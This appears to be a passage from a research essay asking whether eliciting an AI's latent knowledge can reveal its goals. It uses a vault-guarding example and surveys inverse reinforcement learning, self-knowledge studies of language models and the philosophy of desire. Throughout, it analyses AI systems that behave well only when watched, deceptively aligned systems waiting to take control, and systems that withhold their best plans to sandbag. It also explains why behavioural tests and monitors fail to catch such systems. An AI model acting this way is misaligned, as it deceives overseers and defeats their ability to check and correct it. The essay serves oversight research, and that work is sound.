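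A single test distinguishes the loyal AI from the thief-seeking AI if the visitor is as likely to be a thief as a guard. The loyal AI shuts the door, and the thief-seeking AI opens it.

### A wary AI with the same record

The test works because the thief-seeking AI loses nothing if it is caught. A third system, the wary AI, also values a thief's entry at 10, but it loses 20 if the overseers catch it opening the door against the principal's interest, which is when the guard probability is below five-sixths. If the wary AI assigns probability d to being caught, opening the door at a guard probability of 0.5 is worth 5 − 20d to it, so it opens only if d is below 0.25.

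The table shows how much each AI values opening the door, with a shut door always worth 0. The last two columns are for a wary AI that expects close monitoring (d = 0.6) and an AI that expects little monitoring (d = 0.2).

| Probability that the visitor is a guard | Loyal AI | Thief-seeking AI | Wary AI, d = 0.6 | Wary AI, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −2 | 2 | −10 | −2 |
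| 0.5 | −20 | 5 | −7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −44 | 9 | −3 | 5 |

Whenever d is above 0.5, the wary AI makes the same choices as the loyal AI at every guard probability. (If it is certain that the visitor is a guard, it is indifferent, but any slight preference for doing its job would make it open the door.) Overseers who fit values for g and t to its record would find that g = 10 and t = −50 explain every entry. Their model would still be wrong, because it leaves out the outcome that drives the AI's behaviour, which is being caught.

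A perfect ELK reporter would not reveal the difference between the two AIs, because they hold the same beliefs about the visitor and the monitoring. For both, it might report a 0.5 probability that the visitor is a guard and a 0.6 probability that the overseers would notice an improper opening. The loyal AI holds the second belief but does not base its choice on it.

The reporter could still improve the overseers' choice of tests. If it shows that an AI expected monitoring throughout, they know that its good record is weak evidence of loyalty. They can then use the reporter to find occasions when the AI believed that nobody was watching. Even so, a few occasions may not be enough. With d = 0.2, the wary AI behaves well when the guard probability is 0.8 and badly when it is 0.5. With d = 0.3, it turns away every visitor whose guard probability lies between 0.4 and five-sixths, and opens only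 to the visitors who are most likely to be thieves. Overseers who tested it on doubtful cases, expecting these to be the most tempting, would see no bad behavior.

Knowing an AI's beliefs and actions is therefore more useful for refuting its loyalty than for confirming it. If, according to the reporter, the AI gave the visitor a 0.5 probability of being a guard and opened the door anyway, its act was not best for the principal under its own beliefs, so either it does not share the principal's values or it chose badly. But both the loyal AI and a closely watched wary AI would refuse to open the door at 0.5.

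### Inferring rewards from longer records

A real system makes long sequences of choices, each affecting later options. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning study what such sequences reveal about goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and an algorithm looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward function.

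Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. The condition is again a list of inequalities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture (Oh), derives it from the principle that the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows. If the reward depends only on the current state, the immediate part is the same for every action, so the policy is optimal if, in every state, its action leads to at least as much expected future value as any alternative. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions yields 80 inequalities about 20 unknown rewards. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all 80, because it makes every policy equally good.

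Not all of this ambiguity matters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which reward functions would produce the same data from any given source, even in unlimited amounts, and whether the differences between those functions matter for the intended use. If they all lead to the same policy, someone who only wants that policy can use any of them.

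"Potential shaping" is a harmless case. It gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to each later step. A robot might gain a bonus for each step towards a door and lose it again for each step away. Over a whole history the additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so the policy can't affect their total. The original and altered reward functions look quite different but lead to the same behaviour, even if the environment changes.

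Another kind of ambiguity is much more dangerous. Suppose that every visitor to the vault has a 0.9 probability of being a guard. The loyal AI's rewards of 10 for a guard and −50 for a thief give an average of 4 for opening the door. Rewards of −1 for a guard and 49 for a thief give the same average, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 49 = 4. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution, meaning that reward moves between the possible results of an action while its average stays the same. No amount of behaviour in this environment could distinguish the two reward functions. But at a guard probability of 0.5, the averages are −20 and 24, and an AI with the second reward function would still open the door.

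Skalse and colleagues' theorem about transfer generalises the point. For any true reward function, and any training and new environments whose probabilities differ, the reward can be redistributed in a way that leaves each action's average reward in training unchanged but gives any averages at all in the new environment for the actions whose results have changed. The theorem holds only if the reward can depend on what an action leads to, as it must at the vault, where what matters is who gets in. Skalse and colleagues also find that the ambiguity in most sources of data is harmless to an engineer who wants to copy an expert's policy in the same environment. An overseer is in a worse position, because the overseer wants to know what the AI will do once conditions change.

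An agent's mistakes can reveal information about its goals. Boltzmann rationality, a common model of imperfect choice, assumes that an agent is more likely to make a mistake when its options are close in value. At a guard probability of 0.9, opening is worth 4 to the loyal AI and 1 to the thief-seeking AI. If both follow the standard version of this model with its noise parameter at 1, the loyal AI opens about 98% of the time and the thief-seeking AI about 73%. If both were optimal, they would always open, and their actions would not reveal this difference. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons between whole histories similarly reveal how much better one history is, whereas noiseless comparisons reveal only which is better.

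The extra information comes entirely from the assumed form of the noise. If the thief-seeking AI were four times as consistent, it would also open 98% of the time. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that most methods use one of three simple models, all of which effectively assume behaviour is optimal apart from some noise. People rarely behave like that. An AI that hides its preferences when it expects monitoring would fit such a model well if the observer had left monitoring out of the list of things the AI cares about.

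Observing the same agent in different environments is a better remedy. For agents with a particular kind of random variation in their choices, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, resolves the ambiguity. In the redistribution example, a reward of −1 for guards and 49 for thieves can no longer be mistaken for the loyal AI's reward once visitors with a guard probability of 0.5 start to arrive. But the wary AI can still be mistaken for the loyal AI if it expects to be watched in both environments. The environments have to differ in whatever the hidden part of the goal depends on, and the overseers may not know what that is.

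### Agents that may be choosing badly

So far the observer has assumed that the agent pursues its goal competently, or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their mathematics applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function and a decision rule that turns the reward into a policy. (They call the rule a "planner", but it is a mathematical function, not a component like the SmartVault's planner.) The decision rule contains all of the agent's skill, bias and stupidity.

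"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" first proves that any policy is compatible with any reward. For any policy, there is a decision rule that outputs that policy whatever the reward is, so the reward could be anything. The paper combines this with an earlier result to show how bad a mistake could be when an assistant acts for an agent whose reward it can't identify. Whatever policy the assistant adopts, some possible reward makes the loss at least half as large as the worst loss that any policy could cause.

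Taken alone this is not very troubling, because scientists regularly face many theories that fit the data and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity does not help here. They measure the complexity of a reward and decision rule by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

- a reward of zero for everything, with a rule that always outputs the policy
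- a reward of 1 for each action that the policy takes and 0 for any other, with a rule that picks the action with the highest immediate reward
- the negative of that reward, with a rule that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward

A short program can build any of the degenerate pairs from the policy, so they are at most slightly more complex than the policy. No pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than it, because applying the pair's rule to its reward produces the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.

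Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with a less formal argument, that a sensible account of a human being is more complex. Psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods. An accurate decision rule would have to account for the size of this effect and for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds about it, so a sensible account contains many choices that the behaviour doesn't settle.

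One reply is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain what they observe by laws and initial conditions, and these also have degenerate versions, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. If simplicity can't rule out the degenerate pairs for agents, it may not be able to rule out the list either, and few people would give up on physics for that reason. Another reply challenges the conjecture. If an agent's behaviour really does come from an internal reward and a decision rule, the shortest description of the behaviour might be a description of those two parts, which would make the sensible pair about as simple as the degenerate ones. This seems more plausible for a program that searches explicitly for the best-scoring plan than for a human brain or a trained network, which may contain no separate reward. Even where it holds, simplicity would not favour the sensible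 pair over the degenerate ones.

The hardest pair to exclude is the one with both parts reversed. An agent that maximises a reward R behaves exactly like an agent that has the reward −R and always does what is worst by that reward. Adding two minus signs to a program turns one into the other. In the vault example, the loyal AI might be a system that wants thieves in and guards out but always chooses the worst action for achieving that. ELK does not help exclude this reading, because both versions use the same probabilities.

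Nobody would take that reading seriously, because we assume that a goal is what a system's choices are organised to bring about, so a system cannot have a goal that its choices are perfectly organised to prevent. No observation could establish this assumption about what goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and do not object to them. They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want. But they argue that the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the data.

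The practical difficulty for overseers arises when an AI is neither perfectly competent nor perfectly incompetent. Suppose an AI with a long record of good behaviour opens the door when the probability that the visitor is a guard is 0.8. It may have misjudged the visitor, weighed the options badly, or wanted a thief to get in. A reporter can show whether it misjudged the visitor, but not which of the other two explanations is right. The AI's record may not settle this either, because a loyal AI that occasionally makes mistakes could leave the same record as a disloyal one that occasionally takes chances.

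Looking inside the system does not necessarily solve this problem. In a forum exchange with Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete model of a human brain would help without a function to convert a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases. An ELK reporter is a function of this kind, but it extracts only beliefs.

### Predicting an agent in new situations

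Overseers might accept less than a full account of the AI's goal if they could predict what it would do in conditions they have not yet seen. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate the limits of such predictions. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where observers have seen the agent's decisions, their results and the utility it receives. An agent is "weakly predictable" in a new environment if the observers can rule out at least one of its possible decisions.

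Bellot and colleagues' main example is an AI that chooses between treatments A and B and whose goal is for as many patients as possible to have a healthy test result. Blood pressure also affects the result. They give two causal models that match on everything the observers can see, including how often each combination of blood pressure and test result follows each treatment. The AI then has to treat people who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. For these patients, the first model predicts success rates of 80% for A and 20% for B, while the second predicts 40% for A and 80% for B. The AI would choose A if it had the first model and B if it had the second, but its past behaviour doesn't show which one it has.

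The past behaviour limits how much worse one treatment could seem to the AI than the other. Without data, the difference could be as large as 1 in either direction, on a scale where 1 is certain success. With the data, A can seem worse than B by at most 0.4, and B worse than A by at most 0.8. These limits are too loose to rule out either choice. They tighten if the observers have seen the agent act competently in several environments, or if the new conditions were already common in the old environment. If the agent learns only that something has changed, and nobody knows how it interprets the news, its past behaviour gives no information about what it will do next.

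These limits come from not knowing the agent's model of the world, and a solution to ELK would supply much of that model. Overseers could ask what results the AI expects from each treatment in patients who take the other drug. If it expects 80% from A and 20% from B, and is trying to get healthy results, it will choose A. ELK would also help overseers judge whether an AI "intends" to be fair. Bellot and colleagues say it does if, according to its own model, a person's result would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. They prove that behaviour can never establish this. But on their definition it depends on what the AI believes about a hypothetical case, and a reporter might be able to answer a clear enough question about that belief.

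The predictions also depend on knowing what the agent is trying to maximise. Bellot and colleagues discuss an AI that has come to pursue its own idea of a patient's health instead of the test result. If this idea agrees with a healthy test result at least 90% of the time, the limits rise from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.64 and 0.82. If the relationship is completely unknown, both limits return to 1 and no inference is possible. Friedl and colleagues add that these results cover only substitute goals that stay correlated with the intended one when conditions change. The wary AI's goal is not one of these, because its choices agree perfectly with the principal's interests under close monitoring but diverge as soon as it expects to get away with it.

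### Recovering beliefs when the goal is known

Richens and colleagues prove a result in the opposite direction, recovering an agent's model of the world from its policy and goals. Planning algorithms take a model and a goal and produce a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a model and looks for the goal. With the new result, any two of the three can be used to find the third, although finding the goal requires policies from more than one environment.

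Their agent receives instructions, each of which is a goal with up to n steps, and carries them out almost as reliably as the best possible agent. Its failure rate relative to that agent is at most δ. To extract its model, an algorithm gives it goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways and notes which it attempts. For example, it might have to try an action many times and get either at most k successes or more than k. The way it chooses shows which it takes to be likelier, and the value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of the action's chance of success. If the true probability of some result is P, the error in the estimate is at most

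√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a result has a probability of 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. An agent that can follow long instructions must therefore have learned a good deal about how its environment works, whatever its internal design. The exception is an agent that cares only about the immediate result of an action. It can be optimal without this knowledge, and these probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

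Richens and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered an accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. The proof in *General agents contain world models* covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, but its successor, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. According to the original paper, the proof shows only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent "knows" in any deeper sense.

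If we make the slightly different assumption that the agent acts competently according to its own beliefs, the algorithm returns those beliefs instead of the facts. This seems to achieve ELK from behaviour alone, but it can't be used to check an agent's intent because it assumes that the agent is pursuing the goals it received.

In the vault example, suppose the wary AI thinks nobody is watching and opens the door to a visitor who is as likely to be a thief as a guard. Overseers who assume the AI is loyal would infer that it gave the visitor at least a five-sixths probability of being a guard. They would conclude that it was overconfident and perhaps give it a better camera. If they had a reporter that did not depend on any assumption about the AI's goal, they would learn that the AI actually put the probability at 0.5, which would rule out overconfidence as the explanation.

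### Choices in every possible situation

All these gaps narrow as the record grows. A complete record would include the AI's beliefs and what it would choose in every possible situation, even those that its present environment never produces. Those situations matter because, as Skalse and colleagues show, even a full set of preferences between lotteries over possible histories does not determine the reward for events that cannot occur in that environment.

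With such a record, the overseers could tell the wary AI from the loyal one, because the wary AI would let in doubtful visitors whenever it thought monitoring sufficiently unlikely. The point at which it switched would also show how much it minded being caught. At a guard probability of 0.5 it switches when d is 0.25, so the penalty must be four times the 5 units it expects to gain from opening the door. If its preferences met von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the overseers could measure its whole utility function, up to the unit and zero point. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, for an agent that chooses optimally, observing it under all possible dynamics would remove the ambiguity that matters. But the overseers still couldn't tell from the record whether the agent chooses optimally, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

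Overseers who already knew what an AI would do in every situation would hardly need to know its goal, because they could predict its behaviour without it. Knowing the goal is useful when they have observed the AI in only a few situations and want to predict what it will do in others, but those few observations don't determine the goal.

Overseers also couldn't complete the record by careful testing. A choice made in a staged situation reveals the AI's preferences about the real one only if the AI believes the situation is real. A reporter could check that belief, which would make staged tests much more informative than they are today. But the AI that lets guards in to gain control of the building would behave differently only once it had control or believed it did. Overseers can't safely give it control to find out, so they would have to build an imitation that deceived a system that may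 understand its own position better than they do.

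## Whether an AI system's goals are among the things it knows

Overseers could ask an ELK reporter what an AI would do instead of staging a situation to find out. An AI is part of the world it models, and its future acts are physical events. Whether the vault door will open for a stranger at midnight is a question about a physical object, just like whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the AI has beliefs about its own future acts, a reporter that reveals the AI's beliefs about the world should reveal those too.

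The strongest argument that ELK would reveal an AI's goals is that overseers could ask what would happen in hypothetical situations. "Would the door open if nobody could find out?" contains no psychological terms, whereas "What are you trying to achieve?" may have no clear answer. Suppose a visitor is as likely to be a thief as a guard, and the AI thinks it has a 0.1 probability of being caught. A loyal AI would keep the door shut. The wary AI, which keeps thieves out only when it is likely enough to be caught, would open the door, so one honest answer would expose it. Overseers could then ask about thousands of other situations and assemble the complete record of choices that reveals an agent's utilities, without giving the AI control of the building.

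Eliciting an AI system's latent knowledge can verify its intent only if the system has an accurate model of itself and the reporter can access that model. Narrow elicitation must also cover hypothetical questions.

### Whether the system models itself

The SmartVault's predictor receives each sequence of actions from the planner, so it doesn't have to forecast what the planner will choose. It could predict accurately without containing any information about the planner. A forecast from it of whether the door will open next week might be based only on the door's past behavior.

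A system needs more than this if it plans beyond the point where it can specify every action. The value of unlocking an inner gate today depends on what the system will do tomorrow with the gate unlocked. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a powerful AI comparing possible futures may imagine later copies of itself making similar comparisons. A chess program does something similar when it looks ahead, assuming that it will choose its later moves by the same score it is using now. If an AI's forecasts rely on its goal in this way, a reporter could plausibly access the goal.

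The argument is therefore most convincing in the most dangerous cases. A deceptively aligned AI might let guards in today because it expects to control the building later and use it for something else. Its good behaviour depends on that expectation, so the expectation must exist somewhere in the system. Overseers could ask whether guards would still be able to enter one month after the AI took control of all the doors.

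But a system can also have a goal that it does not represent. Imagine a controller that never searches through plans or compares outcomes, but applies habits learned in training directly to its sensor readings. While the camera's power light is on, it opens the door only if the visitor is more than five-sixths likely to be a guard. When the light goes out, it opens the door to probable thieves, unlocks the inner gates and silences the alarm. Together these habits are organised to let thieves reach the diamond, so that is the controller's goal when the light is off. Yet no part of the controller stores a thief's success as a target.

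Suppose this controller also has a predictor with an honest reporter, which correctly answers that a visitor is probably a thief. If the overseers ask what the controller is trying to achieve, the reporter can answer "to keep the diamond safe" and still meet ARC's criterion, because the system does not unambiguously know a better answer. Suppose they then ask whether the door would open for a thief with the light out. If the light has failed before, the predictor may have learned that the door would open. If the light has never failed, the predictor can only extrapolate from nights when it was on, and the reporter will give an honest but wrong answer.

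Language models may also have tendencies that they do not represent as goals. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a study that broke down the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, one of which is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a model can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy. The feature might reflect an explicit goal of being sycophantic, but it could equally reflect a disposition, and the results don't show which.

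He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that are only ready to become active, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. A neural network would encode active attitudes in its activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input) and dormant ones in its weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. ARC's reporter works from the predictor's computation about the case at hand. If a goal exists only as a tendency in the weights, that computation may contain no trace of the goal until something triggers it.

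### What language models can report about themselves

A system may model itself and still be wrong about what it would do, like a person who sincerely expects to return a lost wallet and then keeps it. Researchers have tested language models' self-knowledge using the models' answers rather than an ELK reporter. A correct answer is evidence that the system has the information, but a wrong answer could mean either that the model lacks the information or that it failed to express it.

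In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on the same data for comparison. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, which would not be expected if their self-knowledge came only from those data. Their predictions were also calibrated (roughly, those made with 80% confidence came true about 80% of the time), and changed when the researchers changed the models' behaviour. Binder and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to information about themselves. They leave the limits of this ability in more complex scenarios to future work, and deciding whether to betray one's overseers would be such a scenario.

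In 2025, Betley, Bao and colleagues found that models could describe behaviour they had learned from examples, without being trained to describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models from 2024. They trained one model to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, and another to write code with security flaws. They trained a third to play Make Me Say, a game the model wins if it gets the other player to say a chosen word, either "ring" or "spring", without using the word itself and without the other player being able to guess it afterwards.

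The researchers then asked the models about themselves. They asked the first whether it preferred risk or safety, and the second whether it wrote secure or insecure code. They asked the Make Me Say models which word they wanted the user to say, sometimes offering a list of ten words and sometimes requesting a definition of the word or a film title containing it.

Bozoukov and colleagues changed the models in several ways. The smallest training change adjusted one layer of the network in a single direction, while a much larger one adjusted every layer. They also added a fixed "steering vector" to the original model's activations, without changing its weights. The table shows the percentage of answers they counted as self-aware. The figures for the smallest change come from whichever layer worked best.

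| Behaviour | Smallest training change | Large training change | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | 85 | 82 | 87 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 66 | 72 | 66 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 56 | 68 | 61 |

Make Me Say is the closest of these tasks to pursuing a hidden goal, because the model has to conceal its goal from the other player. It also produced the worst results, with 28% to 44% of answers failing to show self-awareness, depending on the word and the method.

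One steering vector was enough, which is striking but makes the answers harder to interpret. A vector that pushes a model towards risk might make it both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, even if it has no information about its own choices. A model trained on "ring" might pick that word from a list simply because training made the word more prominent. The paper's tables give no scores for the models before these changes. Such scores would have helped to assess this explanation, as would asking the models what some other player wanted.

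In the closest thing to a control, the researchers applied vectors from one task to the other. Vectors from the risk task produced only 18% to 22% self-aware answers about code, and vectors from the code task only 10% or 11% about risk. The vectors therefore did not simply make the models give self-aware answers to whatever they were asked. The directions for the two tasks were also almost unrelated, with similarities between −0.27 and 0.19 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may adopt "self-aware personas" suited to particular contexts instead of developing one general self-awareness.

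If self-knowledge is this patchy, a model's accurate answer about one habit is weak evidence that it will answer accurately about others. In all three tasks, the behaviour also appeared throughout the model's training examples. None tests whether a model knows about something it would do only when it thought nobody was watching. These experiments make it plausible that systems know about their common dispositions, but a hidden goal may affect behaviour only in rare conditions.

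### Telling beliefs from other representations

Even an accurate self-model helps overseers only if the reporter can find it and identify it as a belief. An AI guarding a vault would benefit from representing what a thief thinks, what a guard has noticed and what the overseers expect the AI to do. A reporter that passed on the overseers' expectation would be acting as a human simulator, and would look accurate until the AI did something they didn't expect. A solution to ELK would rule this out wherever it is clear what the system knows, so its value here depends largely on how clearly the AI's beliefs can be distinguished from its other representations.

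Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet, at least to some degree, to count as a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results when someone rewords a statement or combines it with others.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
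- Use: the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output.

High accuracy doesn't show that a probe, a small model that reads another model's internal activity, is tracking truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that on one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". More varied test data would fix that problem, but researchers can only test on well-settled facts, where the true statements are almost always the ones that are easy to verify online or that most Westerners believe. Checking that the probe's answers are consistent doesn't show which of these properties it tracks, because what most Westerners believe can also be largely consistent.

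Checking how an AI system uses a representation seems the best way to tell whether it is the system's own belief or a record of what somebody else thinks. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model whose goal is to tell the truth and one whose goal is to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but would behave very differently. Researchers therefore need to know something about a system's goal to check how it uses a representation. For a predictor, they know that its builders trained it to forecast the camera footage, so they can test whether a representation improves the forecasts. For a planner with an unknown goal, the check requires some of the information that overseers hoped the check would provide.

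A goal is also a different kind of state from a belief, even when both concern the same outcome. An AI that believes a war has broken out is very different from one whose goal is a war. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which would record both kinds of state over time. In his chess example, a log might contain the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. ELK would supply the 80% confidence but neither goal.

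Better ELK could even make goals harder to detect. Suppose a planner stores a representation of its target, which is a thief holding the diamond. A poor reporter might treat this as a forecast and report that a thief will get the diamond, which would at least lead the overseers to investigate. A good reporter would leave the target out because it is not a belief.

Chalmers doubts that the methods used to find beliefs will extend easily to goals. He describes a network that researchers trained to play the board game Othello. They used probes to identify, from the network's internal activity, which squares held black or white tiles. When they altered the activity for one tile, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The researchers could train the probes because they knew the true state of the board. Goals have no equally obvious source of true answers, and this problem would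 also affect any attempt to train a goal reporter.

Philosophers' theories of what mental states represent suggest a reason for the difference. On many of these theories, a belief represents something in the world partly because it is correlated with that thing, as a network's activity is correlated with the tiles on a board. Desires are more closely tied to actions. On one standard principle, a system desires an outcome roughly when its actions would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. Finding a desire this way means inferring it from the system's beliefs and actions, and many different desires can fit the same beliefs and actions.

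### Hypothetical questions

Even if the AI has an accurate self-model and the reporter can read it, "Would the door open if nobody could find out?" may be the wrong kind of question, because it concerns a situation that might never arise. Christiano and colleagues' plan for using ELK to guide a powerful AI also involves asking a hypothetical question, namely how a person would answer a question next week if the AI took one action now and another later. They say it is unclear whether this is reasonable to ask, and they consider it plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead must at least implicitly consider similar possibilities.

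Christiano and colleagues consider hypothetical questions relatively easy when they concern what would follow from each action the AI is considering. The questions become much harder when the AI has to reason about other agents, including future copies of itself, that are weighing several options. Questions about a hidden goal are usually of this harder kind, because they ask what the AI would choose later. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that answering the harder kind would remain an open problem even after researchers had solved narrow ELK.

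ARC's tests for knowledge show why, because they depend on whether tracking a fact improves the system's outputs. If the power light never goes out, the predictor never has to predict footage of the door in the dark. A harmless controller and the one that helps thieves in the dark produce the same footage while the light is on, so the predictor would gain nothing by learning the difference between them. This answers the objection that the question is really about a lasting disposition, which would also affect what the door does on ordinary nights.

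The question also needs more careful wording, because "nobody could find out" might mean that the cameras have lost power, that the overseers have left, or only that the AI believes one of these things. The AI's behavior would depend on its beliefs, so if the cameras lost power but the wary AI suspected a backup, it would behave well.

The reporter is another way for overseers to find out. If the AI knows about the reporter, overseers would have to ask about a world in which it does not exist or has stopped working. They can make the answer more definite by specifying the AI's beliefs and everything else that matters in that world. But the more they specify, the less the situation may resemble anything the AI has had reason to model.

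### Desires as beliefs about what is good

Overseers could avoid questions about conduct altogether if goals were a kind of belief. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent desires a thing to the extent that it believes the thing is good. If they are right, overseers might learn an AI's goal by asking the reporter how good the AI thinks various outcomes would be. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued instead that no belief rationally requires a corresponding desire. David Lewis defended Hume's view in *Desire as Belief* (1988), writing that "we are moved entirely by desire".

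Lewis turned the opposing view into an equation. Let D(A) be how much an agent desires that some proposition A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let G be the proposition that A is good. The Desire-as-Belief thesis says that for every A there is a fixed G such that D(A) = P(G), whatever the agent happens to believe. Lewis's first proof showed that the two sides of the equation respond differently when an agent revises its probabilities. As Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, recount, he later called this proof "needlessly complicated" and published a simpler one in 1996. It can be set out in five steps:

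1. The thesis holds both before and after the agent learns something, so D(A) always equals P(G).
2. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is.
3. After learning A, a rational agent gives G the probability it previously gave to G on the assumption of A, written P(G | A). By the first two steps, D(A) must therefore also equal P(G | A).
4. So P(G) must always equal P(G | A). In other words, whether A is true can never be evidence about whether A is good.
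5. Ordinary learning can break this equality, so a rational agent cannot always satisfy the thesis.

As an example of the last step, let A be the proposition that the door opens tonight. Suppose the agent gives A and G a probability of 0.5 each and treats them as independent. The four combinations of true and false then have a probability of 0.25 each, and P(G) and P(G | A) are both 0.5. The agent then learns that at least one of A and G is true. This rules out one combination and leaves the other three with a probability of one-third each. G is true in two of those three, so P(G) is now two-thirds. But P(G | A) is still 0.5, so D(A) can't equal both.

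*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that the assumption that learning A leaves its desirability unchanged is inconsistent with Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. In that theory, desirability is the value of news, and something the agent already knows is not news, so as A becomes certain, its desirability must approach that of any other certainty. This objection does not save the simple thesis, however, because the same paper, without relying on this assumption, refutes every version with only two levels of goodness.

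Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, claims that principles Lewis accepted disprove an essential assumption of his argument. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests that Lewis's opponents could adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they cause, or say that his proof applies only to extremely idealised agents. On the second reply, the proof wouldn't apply to a trained network, which is not an ideal reasoner. But if the desire-as-belief thesis is also about what ideal rationality requires, overseers can't use it to conclude that a real network's desires match its beliefs.

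Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, offers a more flexible thesis, that a rational agent desires a thing according to its expected goodness, the average of its possible degrees of goodness weighted by their probabilities. If an agent thinks an outcome is equally likely to have a goodness of 10 or 2, it should desire the outcome to degree 6. Broome argues that both Hume's followers and their opponents should accept this thesis, and that it is consistent with decision theory. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, replies that the thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases. According to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Broome's thesis can be consistent with decision theory if the content of the propositions about value is allowed to change.

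Hájek and Pettit defend a similar idea. They let G depend on the agent's own beliefs and values, so that learning something can change which proposition counts as "A is good". In the door example, the agent's desire would then match the probability of a new proposition instead of the old G. Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy, because almost any degree of desire will match the probability of some proposition, and the match does not make it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit reply that the move succeeds even if it is easy, and that several established ethical theories do make goodness or rightness depend on the agent's state of mind.

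Even if Lewis's opponents are right, overseers can't use their theories to infer an AI's goal from its beliefs. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* treats Desire-as-Belief as a requirement of rationality and accepts that ordinary people often violate it. An AI could likewise believe that letting a thief in would be bad and still be disposed to let one in. If "good" means "satisfies the AI's own desires", the relevant belief is about the AI itself, and overseers would again have to know whether its self-model was accurate. If the meaning of "good" depends on the AI's values, overseers would need to know those values before they could tell which proposition to ask about.

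## Whether overseers can judge plans without knowing motives

Overseers would hardly need to know an AI's goal if they could find out in advance what each of its plans would do. They could ask the reporter about a plan's consequences and approve the plan only if the answers were good. The owner of the SmartVault uses the reporter this way and never has to ask why the AI proposed a plan.

This works well at the vault door. If the wary AI proposes to open the door to a visitor it believes is as likely to be a thief as a guard, the overseers learn of that belief from the reporter and refuse. They would also refuse if the proposal came from the thief-seeking AI, or from a loyal AI that had blundered. When the probability that the visitor is a guard is 0.9, they let any of the three open the door, which is the right choice for the principal in each case.

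Honest answers from the reporter could also improve the planner. Human raters would use the reporter to understand each proposed plan before scoring it, and training would reward the planner for high scores. The rewards matter because vetoing bad plans doesn't make an AI useful. An AI that wanted the vault to fail could withhold its best plans and propose safe but slightly worse ones, and the reporter would truthfully describe each one as harmless. The overseers would notice only if they thought of a better plan and asked the reporter about it too.

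### Leaving the hard questions to later people

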